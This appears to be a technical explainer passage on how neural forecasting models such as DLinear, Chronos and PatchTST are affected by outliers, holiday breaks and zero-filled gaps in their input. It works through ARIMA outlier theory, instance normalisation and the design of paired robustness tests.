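# How neural forecasting models fail on outliers, periodicity breaks and zero-filled gaps in their input

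## What a forecasting model does with its input, and three ways the input goes wrong

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values. Electricity companies use it to forecast demand, and banks use it to forecast how much cash an ATM will need. A neural forecasting model is a neural network trained on many examples to make such predictions. These models now lead public forecasting benchmarks, but they still depend on the input they receive when forecasting, and in daily operation some of those values are wrong, or correct but atypical. For example, a meter may send one wildly wrong reading, a public holiday may interrupt the weekly pattern, or a link may fail for six hours and the database may fill the gap with zeros.

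### One week in, one day out

An imagined town's hourly electricity load averages 50 megawatts (MW) and follows a daily and a weekly cycle. At midnight on Sunday, the operator wants a forecast of Monday's load. The model receives the last 168 hourly values, one full week from Monday to Sunday. These values are the input window (often called the context or lookback window), and the window's last time step is the forecast origin. The 24 hours ahead are the horizon. The model is a function f that turns a window x of L values into a forecast ŷ of H values, here with L = 168 and H = 24. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two lengths in some of its tests on real electricity data.

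Once Monday has passed, the operator can score the forecast against the actual loads y. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, (1/H) Σ |y − ŷ|. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses, (1/H) Σ (y − ŷ)². A forecast that misses every hour by 2 MW has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. A forecast that is exact for 23 hours and misses the last by 48 MW also has an MAE of 2, but its MSE is 96, so the choice of measure matters when damaged input ruins only a few hours of the forecast. For models that output a probability distribution instead of a single number, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The manual for *percentile_score*, a function in the R package fabletools, defines it as ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution.

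Before the network does anything, the software rescales the window, because networks train better on inputs centred near zero. The older method subtracts one mean and divides by one standard deviation, both computed once over all the training data. A widely adopted alternative is instance normalisation, which rescales each input window by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and then undoes this on the forecast:

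x̃ = (x − μ) / σ, and then ŷ = σ · f(x̃) + μ

If the town's demand over the week has a mean of 50 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, an evening peak of 65 MW enters the network as 1.5. If the network outputs −1.2 for 3 a.m. on Monday, that converts back to a forecast of 38 MW. The best-known version of this normalisation, reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), adds a learned scale and shift, but removing them made almost no difference in tests by Berthelier and colleagues.

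Instance normalisation can greatly reduce forecasting error. Berthelier and colleagues trained the same network with each method and tested it on electricity users and dates absent from the training data. The MSE was 23.55 with training-set statistics, 0.93 with instance normalisation, and 0.59 with instance normalisation and a training loss computed in rescaled units. On road traffic, where sensors differ less from one another and over time, instance normalisation did somewhat worse than training-set statistics (7.30 against 6.51). The more important drawback here is that the window's own values set its scale, so a faulty value affects how every value in the window is scaled.

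### The families of model

The simplest forecasting rules require no training. The naive rule repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon. The seasonal-naive rule repeats the last value from the same point in the cycle, so with a weekly cycle, its forecast for Monday at 09:00 is the previous Monday's load at 09:00. Researchers use both as baselines because a trained model that is less accurate than these rules is hardly worth running.

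A linear model computes each forecast hour as a weighted sum of the window's values, with weights that stay fixed after training. For the town, that means 24 × 168 = 4,032 weights. DLinear, the most common example in the literature, first splits the window into a trend and a seasonal part. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe how this small model matched or beat the complex transformers of its day on their own benchmarks. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) reports a similar result from 2023, in which a linear model with RevIN outperformed most deep models on standard datasets. Although these results are dated, they explain why linear models still appear in robustness tests.

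Recurrent networks process the values in order and update a hidden state at every hour. This state is a list of numbers that has to summarise all the values so far. DeepAR, the standard example, outputs a probability distribution for the next value.

A transformer is a network built around attention, an operation that takes weighted averages over units called tokens and recomputes the weights from each window. Early forecasting transformers used one token per time step. A patch-based transformer such as PatchTST groups consecutive values into short blocks called patches and makes each patch one token. With 24-hour patches, the town's week becomes 7 tokens instead of 168, and each token represents the pattern of one day. Attention requires computation that grows with the square of the number of tokens, so these patches reduce it by a factor of roughly 24². A related design, iTransformer, turns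 each variable's entire history into one token.

A foundation model is a forecaster pretrained on many series and applied to a new one without further training, called zero-shot use. The town's week serves as a prompt, which influences the forecast without changing the model's parameters. The original Chronos assigns each rescaled value to one of a fixed set of bins, then predicts the next bins in the sequence as a language model predicts the next tokens in a text. TimesFM and Moirai work on patches of real values.

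Models also differ in how they predict the horizon. Direct models predict all 24 hours in one pass. Step-by-step models, such as DeepAR, predict the first hour, append that prediction to the input as though the meter had measured it, then predict the second hour, and so on. The prediction for the last hour therefore depends partly on the 23 before it. Errors can accumulate over these steps, and if a damaged value distorts an early prediction, that prediction becomes input for the later ones.

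On ordinary data, foundation models have much lower error than DeepAR and DLinear. Chen and Wang took scores on 14 July 2026 from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 tasks that sets the seasonal-naive rule's error at 1. DeepAR scored 0.853 and DLinear 0.846, while Moirai-2.0 scored 0.516, TimesFM-2.5 0.490 and Chronos-2 0.485. Some of the foundation models' lead may come from test series, or close relatives of them, that were already in the pretraining data, and outsiders can rarely check this. The average over 97 tasks also doesn't show how a model handles a damaged input window.

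### A spike, a holiday and an outage

An outlier is one or a few input values far from what the series' pattern implies, whether a spike or a dip. Suppose the town's load on Thursday at 15:00 is 55 MW, but a slipped decimal point makes the meter read 550. Because outliers are judged against the pattern rather than the overall range, a load of 35 MW is ordinary at four in the morning but an outlier at six in the evening. No fixed threshold separates an outlier from an ordinary extreme, so every experimenter has to choose one. Hyndman (2021), in *Detecting time series outliers*, shows a daily gold-price series with a typing error of about $100. Drawing a straight line between the neighbouring days gave a replacement of $495, close to the true price.

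Suppose instead that the Monday at the start of the window was a public holiday, with the low, late-rising load of a Sunday. Every reading is correct, but the series has a periodicity break, which is a temporary departure from a repeating cycle in timing, shape or size. A check on single values may well miss the break, because each of the holiday's 24 loads would be normal on a Sunday. The weekly seasonal-naive rule copies the holiday hour by hour into the forecast for the following Monday, which is not a holiday.

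In the third case, the meter's link fails from midnight to six on Saturday, and the database stores a zero for each hour, although the town is still using about 35 MW. A zero-filled gap is a run of missing values replaced by zeros, which the model treats as measurements. On the scale of the undamaged week, each zero becomes −5, lower than any real load. If the software instead fills the gap after rescaling, each zero represents the average load of 50 MW, which is a much milder fault.

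Zeros stored in place of missing values are fairly common in real data. In the web-traffic records of *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of forecasting rare events, most of the zeros the models had to predict are missing page views. Researchers also insert zeros on purpose, as in the robustness test in *Rethinking Patch Based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Semantic Structured Partitioning* (2026), which overwrites up to 30% of the input values with zeros. The alternative is masking, which marks missing values so that the model does not treat filler as data. *$t_0$* (2026) presents a foundation model of the same name that treats missing values as unobserved in this way.

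### Faulty readings and real events

A forecasting model should ignore faulty readings but adjust to real events that affect future load. The slipped decimal point in Thursday's reading has no effect on Monday's load, so the model should make the same forecast it would have made from the correct reading. If a new factory had caused the jump, the extra load might still be there on Monday, and a forecast that ignored it would be wrong for as long as the factory ran.

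An anomaly caused by a real event may not affect the future. A holiday, for example, can have no further effect by the following Monday. *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk, 2025) therefore classifies anomalies by their effect on the future rather than their cause. An input-only anomaly ends before the forecast horizon begins, while an input-and-output anomaly continues into it.

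They tested six models on records of cash demand at ATMs, with windows of 128 steps and a horizon of 64. The training data were clean, but they injected a surge into the test data. The surge rose quickly and decayed slowly, a shape they had fitted to a real event, and its peak added less than twice the series' mean. In the input-only condition, the surge began in the first half of the window and they left the future values unchanged. In the other condition, it began 85% to 95% of the way through the window, and they also added its continuation to the future values. The table gives each model's MAE in rescaled units.

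| Model | Clean | Surge in input only | Surge in input and future |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet (convolutional) | 0.232 | 0.276 | 0.369 |
| iTransformer | 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.359 |
| PAttn (patches and attention) | 0.255 | 0.269 | 0.341 |
| TimeXer (transformer) | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.324 |
| Informer (early transformer) | 0.275 | 0.276 | 0.301 |
| Autoformer (early transformer) | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.332 |

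All six models did worse in both conditions, though Informer did only slightly worse when it should have ignored the surge. TimesNet, the most accurate on clean data, did 19% worse when it should have ignored the surge and 59% worse when it should have followed it. A future that contains a surge is harder for any model to predict, so misreading the window can explain only part of the 59%. The two conditions also place the surge at different points in the window, so a model could in principle learn to tell them apart by position.

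The harder case is when the same input window can precede two different outcomes. Suppose Sunday's last hour reads 90 MW where the pattern implies 40 MW. The next hour will be near 40 MW if the meter made an error and near 90 MW if a factory started up, but a model that receives only the window has to give the same forecast in both cases. If four out of five such jumps in the past were faults, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 MW, a load that occurs in neither case. Forecasting 40 MW minimises expected absolute error but is about 50 MW too low one time in five. More training data would improve the estimate of how often such jumps are faults, but identifying the cause of this one takes other information, such as a fault flag from the meter or readings from neighbouring meters.

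The same ambiguity affects the choice of rescaling method. Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, point out that outliers distort the mean and standard deviation that RevIN relies on, and that the median is more robust to them. But they argue that a spike can also be the first sign of a more volatile period, in which case the inflated standard deviation helps by widening the forecast's swings. They base this argument on how the statistics work and did not test it on matched faults and events.

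Forecasters have an advantage when they know from the news that something has happened. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024) compares strategies for known interruptions such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A highly adaptive model follows the event, but it largely loses the earlier seasonal pattern and sometimes fits noise. Marking the period as missing preserves the old pattern and produces a forecast of "what might have been", which suits a series that will return to normal. Someone still has to judge when the disruption began and ended.

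### Damage in the input, in training and in the scores

The same six zeros have different effects depending on which part of the data they are in. Zeros in the input window at forecast time distort the forecasts made that week, then drop out of the window. Zeros in the training data change the parameters the model learns, which affects every later forecast. *Which Deep Learner?* (2026), a comparison of models for network traffic, examines this effect by training separate versions of each model on series with the anomalies left in. Zeros in the future values used for scoring don't change the forecast, but they make its measured error wrong, so a perfect forecast of 35 MW is scored as an error of 35 MW.

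A method that protects against one kind of damage may not protect against another. Ekstrand and colleagues tested RobustTSF, a method designed for faulty training data, on road-traffic records. Its MAE was 0.193 when the training and test data were both clean, and 0.196 when 30% of the training points had random spikes. When the training data was clean but 30% of the test points had the same kind of spikes, the MAE rose to 0.787.

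One dataset can hold all three kinds at once. The models in *When, Not How Much* were trained on web-traffic series that record missing days as zeros, and these zeros also appear in the input windows and the values used for scoring. Two of the study's checks keep only windows with few or no missing days, which cleans the input but not the scoring values. The remaining windows also come from a different mix of series, so the change in scores does not measure how much the zeros worsen the forecasts.

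## How a damaged value reaches the forecast, in theory

Statisticians worked out how bad readings affect the forecasts of ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving-average) models decades before neural forecasters became common. ARIMA models forecast a series from weighted sums of its past values and past forecast errors. Because they are linear, simple algebra gives the exact change in the forecast that a bad reading causes. For neural networks, exact answers are possible only in special cases. In other cases, theory can identify the paths through which a bad reading may affect the forecast, but the size of the effect depends on the trained weights.

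### Outliers in ARIMA models

In the first-order autoregressive model, AR(1), each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous value plus a random shock: x(t) = φ · x(t−1) + ε(t), with x measured from the series' mean. The forecast h steps after the last value x(T) is φ^h · x(T). If φ = 0.8 and a meter error makes the last reading too high by a, the forecast is too high by 0.8a at step 1, 0.33a at step 5 and 0.11a at step 10. The same error one step earlier would have no effect, because the AR(1) forecast uses only the last value.

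This kind of error is an additive outlier, which changes one reading but not the underlying process. In an innovation outlier, the random shock is unusually large and the process carries it forward. Future values do rise by 0.8a, 0.64a and so on, so the AR(1) forecast is right to rise by the same amounts. Fox introduced this distinction in 1972. Chen and Liu (1993) also cover two other types in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*. A level shift moves the series permanently, while a temporary change fades by a constant factor per step, for which they suggest 0.7. The table shows the situation at step 5 when each type affects the last reading.

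| Type of outlier | Actual effect on the series | Effect on the AR(1) forecast | Resulting forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | +0.33a | 0.33a too high |
| Temporary change | +0.17a | +0.33a | 0.16a too high |
| Innovation | +0.33a | +0.33a | none |
| Level shift | +a | +0.33a | 0.67a too low |

All four rows start from the same last reading. Chen and Liu estimate an outlier's size from the one-step forecast errors from the outlier onward. When the outlier is the last reading, there is only one such error, so the estimates for all four types are the same and the type cannot be identified from the data. The faulty meter and the new factory, which produce the same input window, are an example of this problem.

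One more reading only partly helps identify the type of outlier. With φ = 0.8, the next one-step error (leaving out noise) is −0.8a after an additive outlier, −0.1a after a temporary change, 0 after an innovation outlier and +0.2a after a level shift. If a is five times the size of a typical shock, the error after an additive outlier is four standard deviations below zero, which makes this type easy to recognise. The errors for the other three types lie within 1.5 standard deviations of one another, so ordinary noise can easily hide the differences. In a companion paper on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) propose a lower detection threshold near the forecast origin and treat the remaining ambiguity as a reason to combine statistical forecasts with human judgement.

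*The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* (Ledolter, 1989) derives how much the mean squared forecast error rises when the forecaster ignores an additive outlier. Part of the rise is the carry-over from the bad reading to the forecast, and the rest comes from bias in the coefficients, which are estimated from the same damaged series. Only the carry-over affects a neural network whose parameters were fixed before the fault. Ledolter found that the total rise is small unless the outlier is close to the forecast origin. Prediction intervals were much more sensitive because the outlier inflates the estimated variance of the shocks.

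How long the error lasts over the horizon depends on the model. Simple exponential smoothing, a special case of ARIMA, forecasts the same weighted average of past values at every step. If the last value has a weight of 0.3, an error of a in that value shifts the whole forecast by 0.3a, and the same error five steps earlier still shifts it by 0.05a. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) likewise reports that the harm from untreated level shifts and temporary changes depends on the type of ARIMA model and the distance from the forecast origin.

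The same algebra applies to any linear forecaster, including DLinear when it runs without window rescaling. An error of *a* in one input value changes each forecast step by *a* times the weight connecting that input value to that step.

### Copying a past cycle

Let e be the forecast error on clean input and s the shift in the forecast that the damage causes. The squared error on damaged input is then (e + s)² = e² + 2es + s². In a single window, 2es can be positive or negative, so a fault occasionally improves a forecast. If the clean errors are unrelated to the fault, this term averages to about zero over many windows, and the MSE rises by about the average of s².

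The seasonal-naive rule gives one past value a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for long horizons as ŷ(t+h) = y(t − p + 1 + ((h − 1) mod p)), where p is the period. The forecast repeats the last full cycle until the horizon ends.

Suppose an hourly series has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a period of 24, and a model forecasts the next 96 hours by copying the last day. A spike of 7.5 in that day appears four times in the forecast and adds 4 × 7.5² / 96 = 2.34 to the MSE. Forecasting the mean at every hour would have an MSE of about 1, so one bad reading makes copying the last day worse than ignoring the cycle.

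Averaging the same hour over the last seven days divides the spike by 7 and its contribution to the MSE by 49, which leaves 0.048. The spike affects seven days of forecasts instead of one, but its total contribution over those days is a seventh of what copying adds in one day. Averaging helps less under MAE, where the spike adds at most 0.31 to the error of the copying rule and at most 0.045 to that of the average. The spike would barely change a median over the same seven days.

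A holiday damages the forecast through many small errors. Suppose the town's load on the holiday Monday runs 12 MW below normal for ten working hours. The weekly rule copies the shortfall into the next Monday and adds 10 × 12² / 24 = 60 MW² to that day's MSE. A single faulty reading would have to be wrong by 38 MW to add as much, but no hour of the holiday is more than 1.2 standard deviations from its usual load. The holiday has this effect even though it is the oldest day in the window. An AR(1) forecast would ignore a day that old, but the weekly rule copies it in full and ignores Sunday, the most recent day.

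Suppose the daily cycle is a pure sine wave and the last day ran δ hours late before the normal timing resumed. A forecast that copies that day has an MSE of 4 · sin²(πδ/24) times the series' variance. A one-hour delay therefore adds an error of 0.07 times the variance, a three-hour delay 0.59, a four-hour delay 1.0 and a six-hour delay 2.0. The four-hour error is the same as that of a flat forecast at the mean. A one-hour delay would add more error on a real load curve with a steep morning rise than on a sine wave.

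Training on clean data favours the safer rule only in some cases. If every cycle is the same pattern plus independent noise of variance v, copying one cycle has an MSE of 2v and averaging seven has an MSE of about 1.14v, so averaging is more accurate with or without faults. If the pattern drifts from week to week, the latest cycle is the best guide. Training on clean windows then favours copying that cycle and does not penalise the greater exposure to a bad reading. These results are exact for the two rules, but where a particular trained network lies between them has to be measured.

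Cakiroglu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing the copying rule with six networks on seven benchmarks. When the networks received only 12 past steps, the rule, which could look further back, had 8% to 44% lower MSE on four benchmarks. This advantage disappeared as the networks' windows grew long enough to contain the cycle, so the networks evidently extract the cycle from the window when they can. MSE alone isn't enough to tell whether they do this by copying or averaging.

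The comparison also suggests how much lost readings alone can raise the error. On one benchmark with a strong daily cycle of 96 steps, cutting the window from 96 steps to 12 raised the networks' mean MSE from 0.332 to 0.834. On another with the same period but a weak cycle, the same cut raised the error only from 0.181 to 0.228. A gap that removes most of the last cycle could do similar harm even if the input marked exactly which values were missing.

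### Foundation models that copy motifs

Some foundation models appear to copy from their input without any fixed period. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, describe this behaviour in Chronos and turn it into an explicit procedure. The procedure takes the last few values of the window, searches the rest of the window for the most similar stretch by Euclidean distance, and outputs whatever followed that stretch.

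The copying procedure had lower error than all the foundation models in a comparison on 135 simulated chaotic systems, with windows of 512 values. Chronos came closest among the transformers. On recordings from coupled electronic circuits, the MAE over 50 steps was 0.083 for the copying procedure, 0.111 for Chronos and 0.349 for Chronos-Bolt, a later model in the same family. Forecasts from Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Time-MoE often flattened towards the mean instead of continuing the oscillation.

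The evidence that Chronos copies comes from its behaviour. Zhang and Gilpin suggest, by analogy with work on language models, that the copying could arise from induction heads, circuits in transformers that complete a sequence by repeating whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Chronos beat the copying procedure when the window was short, so copying cannot be its only method.

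*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix et al., 2025) traces the difference between Chronos and Chronos-Bolt partly to their training losses. Chronos classifies the next value into a bin, so it can keep several possible continuations separate. Chronos-Bolt predicts quantiles under a regression loss, which draws the forecast towards the median of the possible continuations. Chronos should therefore reproduce a past spike in full in some of its sampled forecasts, while Chronos-Bolt should dilute it.

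For the explicit copying procedure, the effect of damage depends on where it lies:

- In the stretch that the procedure copies, a spike reappears in the forecast at full size.
- In a stretch that would otherwise have been the best match, a spike of size a adds roughly a² to the squared distance. The search moves on to the next-best stretch, which does little harm if the window holds many similar cycles.
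- In the last few values, a spike changes the search itself. If q is the true recent stretch, m a candidate and i the position of the spike, the squared distance becomes ‖q − m‖² + 2a(qᵢ − mᵢ) + a². The a² is the same for every candidate, but the middle term favours candidates with a high value at position i. A false high reading at 2 a.m. can thus steer the search to an evening, and the copied forecast then starts at the wrong time of day.

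A zero-filled gap at the end of the window is a severe case of the same problem. If the window contains an earlier zero-filled outage, those zeros match the recent ones perfectly, and the forecast repeats whatever came after that outage. All this follows from the procedure's definition. Applying the same reasoning to Chronos is conjecture, because Zhang and Gilpin compared the models on trajectories without injected faults.

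### How instance normalisation spreads the damage

With instance normalisation, a bad value affects the forecast even if the network gives it no weight, because it changes the window's statistics. In the general form that *NoRIN* (2026) sets out, the model uses these statistics to transform both the input and the output, so an error in them affects the forecast through both.

If one value xᵢ in a window of L values rises by a, the new mean and variance are

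μ′ = μ + a/L

σ′² = σ² + 2a(xᵢ − μ)/L + a²(1/L − 1/L²)

Adding a spike of 7.5 to an average reading in a window of 96 standardised values moves the mean by only 0.08 but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.26, so rescaling shrinks the other values by a fifth. In the town's data, the slipped decimal point that turns 55 MW into 550 in a window of 168 values raises the mean from 50 to 52.9 MW and the standard deviation from 10 to 39.7 MW. The difference between a night at 38 MW and an evening peak at 65 MW falls from 2.7 to 0.68 in the rescaled input. After rescaling, the spike can never exceed √(L − 1), about 12.9 here, however large the false reading, but the rest of the week flattens towards a straight line as that reading grows.

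Zeros strongly change the mean and standard deviation when the series lies far above zero. If a fraction g of the values becomes zero and the gap removes a typical mix of values, then μ′ = (1 − g)μ and σ′² = (1 − g)σ² + g(1 − g)μ². For example, zeros over a quarter of a series with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 give a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 44. After rescaling, the genuine readings centre on 0.57 instead of 0, with less than a quarter of their former spread. Almost all of the new variance comes from the distance between 100 and zero, so filling the gap after rescaling is a milder fault.

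What happens next depends on the network. For a linear network without bias terms, f(u) = Wu, the forecast is

ŷ = σ′ · W(x′ − μ′)/σ′ + μ′ = Wx′ + (1 − r)μ′

where x′ is the damaged window and r is the sum of the weights for the forecast step in question. The standard deviation cancels, so its inflation has no effect at all. The mean cancels only if the weights sum to 1. Seasonal copying meets this condition, so instance normalisation neither helps nor harms it. With r = 0.6 and the quarter of zeros above, the forecast falls by 0.4 × 25 = 10, a full standard deviation of the clean series, even if every weight on the gap is zero. A bias term b brings the scale back in by adding σ′b to the forecast. With b = 0.2 the larger scale raises the forecast by 6.8, which here happens to offset part of the fall.

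More generally, the scale cancels if multiplying the rescaled input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Networks built only from linear layers without bias terms and rectified linear units (which replace negative values with zero) have this property. Softmax attention and saturating functions such as the hyperbolic tangent generally break it.

A toy forecaster that uses only the last value shows the difference. Suppose that value is correct at 65 MW, and the slipped decimal point is elsewhere in the window. With f(u) = 0.8u, the error moves the forecast from 62.0 to 62.6 MW, entirely by changing the mean. With f(u) = tanh(u), the forecast moves from 59.1 to 64.6 MW, because the inflated scale reduces u from 1.5 to 0.3, where tanh is nearly linear and hardly damps it.

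These equations hold for any trained network with instance normalisation, but they don't determine how large the effect is in a deep model. The network may have learned to handle windows in which one extreme value flattens the rest, or its training data may have contained no such windows. The net effect of adding instance normalisation to a given network can therefore only be found by measuring it.

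Replacing the mean with the median, which Fu and Yang discuss as a more robust statistic, limits the first part of the problem. In the series with a quarter of zeros, the median falls from 100 to about 96 if the genuine values follow a normal distribution, while the mean falls to 75. The scale is harder to protect. Fu and Yang propose multiplying the median absolute deviation by the ratio of the standard deviation to the median absolute deviation. If both are computed from the same damaged window, the median absolute deviation cancels out, which leaves the ordinary standard deviation and the full effect of the outlier.

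### Scaling in Chronos and Chronos-2

The same fault affects the two main Chronos designs differently. The original model, described in *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024), divides each value by the window's mean absolute value and subtracts nothing. It then assigns the result to one of about 4,000 bins between −15 and 15, placing anything outside that range in the nearest end bin.

A spike of size a raises this scale by only about a/L, whereas a large spike raises the standard deviation to about a/√L. The 550 MW reading raises the town's scale by 6%, from 50 to 52.9 MW, but nearly quadruples the standard deviation. The ordinary pattern therefore keeps its shape under this scaling. However, the spike stays in the input at 10.4 times the scale, well within the permitted range. The cut-off affects only larger errors. For example, a reading of 5,500 MW would raise the scale to 82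 MW and be reduced to roughly 1,240 MW before entering the model.

Zeros lower the mean absolute value, so the remaining readings become larger after scaling. If a quarter of the values are zeros and the genuine readings average 100, their scaled average rises from 1.0 to 1.33 and their spread increases by a third. The zeros stay exactly zero, which Ansari, Stella and colleagues regard as an advantage because a zero often has a real meaning, such as no sales or no solar power at night. However, a false zero then looks the same as a true one. If more than 14 in 15 values are zeros, the typical genuine reading exceeds 15 times the scale and is cut off. The model has a separate token for missing values, but this helps only if the data pipeline marks the gap as missing.

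Chronos-2 subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear around zero and grows like a logarithm for large values. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) introduced this last step in *Chronos-2* to stabilise the variance and reduce the influence of outliers on the training objective. The 550 MW reading, which standardisation alone would turn into 12.5, enters the network as 3.2. But the compression comes after standardisation, so it cannot correct the inflated standard deviation, and the evening peak of 65 MW still drops from 1.2 to 0.3.

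The compression also affects the forecast when the network's output is converted back to megawatts. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) writes this reverse step as ŷ = b · sinh(û) + a, where û is the network's output and a and b are the offset and scale from the window. If the network averaged the token value of the spike with an ordinary value near zero, the forecast would be about 148 MW, whereas averaging on the uncompressed scale would give about 301 MW. If the network copied the spike exactly, the forecast would be the full 550 MW.

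Chronos-2 handles missing values differently. It excludes them from the mean and standard deviation and records their positions in a mask. After scaling, it replaces them with zeros, which then represent the window's average. Gaps marked as missing therefore don't affect the scale, but if the database has already filled them with zeros, Chronos-2 treats those zeros as real readings and they distort the mean and standard deviation.

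### Saturating units and step-by-step forecasts

Recurrent networks have a built-in limit on the effect of a single value. In the simplest version, one unit updates its state h from the input x as h(t) = tanh(u · h(t−1) + v · x(t)). The tanh function stays between −1 and 1. It returns 0.9999 for an input of 5 and practically the same for 500, so making a large spike a hundred times larger changes almost nothing. In a linear model, the shift in the forecast would also become a hundred times larger. Once normal readings resume, the effect on the state shrinks to at most |u| times its previous size at each step, provided |u| is below 1. With u = 0.5, it is at most about 0.06 after five steps.

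The long short-term memory unit, a common recurrent design, has a similar bound. Its stored value is c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g, where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the new content g lies between −1 and 1. One input can therefore add or subtract at most 1 through the new content. It may still do damage, because it can also drive f to zero and erase everything the unit had accumulated.

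The limit applies to the network's rescaled output. If instance normalisation surrounds the network, the software multiplies that output by σ′, which grows in proportion to a large spike, so the forecast in megawatts has no fixed bound. Scaling by the mean absolute value weakens the protection less because that scale grows more slowly. A transformer that normalises its internal vectors just before a final linear layer also has a bounded output, so the mathematics doesn't justify a general expectation that recurrent models are more robust than transformers.

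Feeding predictions back into the input can slow or reverse the recovery from a damaged value. If each prediction responds to the previous value with a slope of 0.8, as in the AR(1) model, an initial error shrinks to 0.5% of its size after 24 steps. With a slope of 1.1, it grows almost tenfold. In a network, the slope varies with the input, and the error after many steps depends on the product of the slopes at each step. Models with longer memories can also repeat an error as part of a pattern. The original Chronos forecasts step by step, so a spike that it copies once becomes a second example of a daily spike. That second example may make a third more likely, though this is again a conjecture. Chronos-2 predicts many steps in one pass, which removes the feedback, but it can still copy a spike from the window.

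### Patches and attention

In a patch-based transformer, a single bad reading alters the token for its whole patch. With 24-hour patches, the slipped decimal point damages one of the week's seven tokens, and the other 23 hours of Thursday reach the attention layers only through that token. iTransformer uses one token per variable, so the bad value alters the only token that represents the load series.

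Smaller patches confine the fault to a shorter stretch but may fit the cycle badly. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports a patch length of 16 values. In hourly data, a day then spans one and a half patches, so each hour of the day falls at the same place in a patch only every 48 hours. According to Yu and colleagues, such a mismatch can distort the frequencies that the network receives. A late or shortened day adds a further mismatch by changing the contents of several consecutive patches.

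Yu and colleagues also prove that patches with similar frequencies become tokens close to a shared low-dimensional space, while patches with different frequencies can become tokens in nearly perpendicular directions. The second part assumes random weights, as in an untrained network. In their experiments, a trained Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 captured slow variation much better than fast variation. An isolated spike contains all frequencies equally, so such a model might usefully blur much of it away, though this does not follow from the theorem.

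Attention can increase or reduce a damaged value's influence on the forecast. It assigns each token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If the town's seven daily tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.14. Damage that raises Thursday's score by 3 gives that day a weight of 0.77 and leaves 0.04 for each of the others. Damage that lowers the score by 3 reduces Thursday's weight to 0.008, which practically removes the day from the average. The same architecture can respond either way, depending on the parameters it learned in training.

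## How robustness tests are built and scored

Theory can explain how a damaged value can reach the forecast, but how far it moves the forecast of a particular trained network has to be measured. The usual method is a paired test, in which the model forecasts from a clean and a damaged copy of the same input window and both forecasts are scored against the same future values. The test's settings and the choice of error measure can change which model looks most robust.

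### The paired test

For the town, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a week of loads with no known faults, together with the 24 loads that the meter recorded on the following Monday.
2. Copy the week and damage the copy by a rule with stated parameters, such as adding 495 MW to one randomly chosen hour.
3. Forecast Monday from both copies with the same trained model.
4. Compute the error of each forecast against the recorded Monday loads, which stay unchanged.

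Researchers average the forecast error over many windows, both on the undamaged copies (the clean error, C) and on the damaged copies (the fault-time error, F). They then report either the degradation ratio F/C, where 1 means no loss of accuracy, or the absolute degradation F − C.

In a paired test, the two copies of a window differ only in the damage, so the damage must cause any difference in error. If an operator instead compared weeks with meter faults to weeks without them, the error might differ because the faulty weeks were also stormy, when load is harder to forecast anyway.

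A robustness test needs many pairs of clean and damaged inputs because a fault sometimes improves a forecast by chance. If the clean forecast has error e and the damage shifts it by s, the squared error changes by 2es + s², and the first term averages out only over many windows. Suppose e has a standard deviation of 1 and s is 0.5 in every window. Then s² adds 0.25 to the squared error, but the average of 2es over 20 windows has a standard deviation of 0.22, which could hide that increase. Over 10,000 windows, the standard deviation falls to 0.01. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 windows for each combination of dataset, fault type and severity, which can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a mild loss. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) draws 10,000 windows per dataset.

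Scoring forecasts from the clean and damaged copies of the input against the same recorded future assumes that the damage is a measurement fault, such as a slipped decimal point, and that the real process was unaffected. Windmann and colleagues therefore leave out changes in the physical process, faults that cascade through a system, and control loops in which the forecast affects what happens next. In those cases the correct future was never recorded, and estimating it would take a simulator.

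One of the four fault types in TS-Fault changes the trend, level and seasonal pattern from some point in the input window onward and deletes blocks of readings around the change, but keeps the original future as the target. For a town's electricity demand, this would be like adding a new factory's 20 MW to every reading from Friday onward, then scoring the forecast against a Monday without the factory. A model that continues at the higher level adds 400 MW² to its MSE. That penalty is fair if the meter has drifted, but if the factory is real, the higher forecast is correct. Zhao and colleagues describe this fault as a change in the process that generates the data, which fits a new factory better than a drifting meter. Ekstrand and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the target too, although their comparison then includes the extra difficulty of predicting the new target.

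### Choosing the damage

Windmann and colleagues use one severity scale, s, for all eight of their damage rules, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the strongest setting). The table shows the five rules closest to outliers, periodicity breaks and gaps. Each input window has 96 hourly values. A channel is one variable in a series with several.

| Rule | Damage at severity s | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
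| Spike | Adds 7.5s standard deviations to one random reading per affected channel | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Slows half of the window by a factor of 1 + 4s | 5 times slower |
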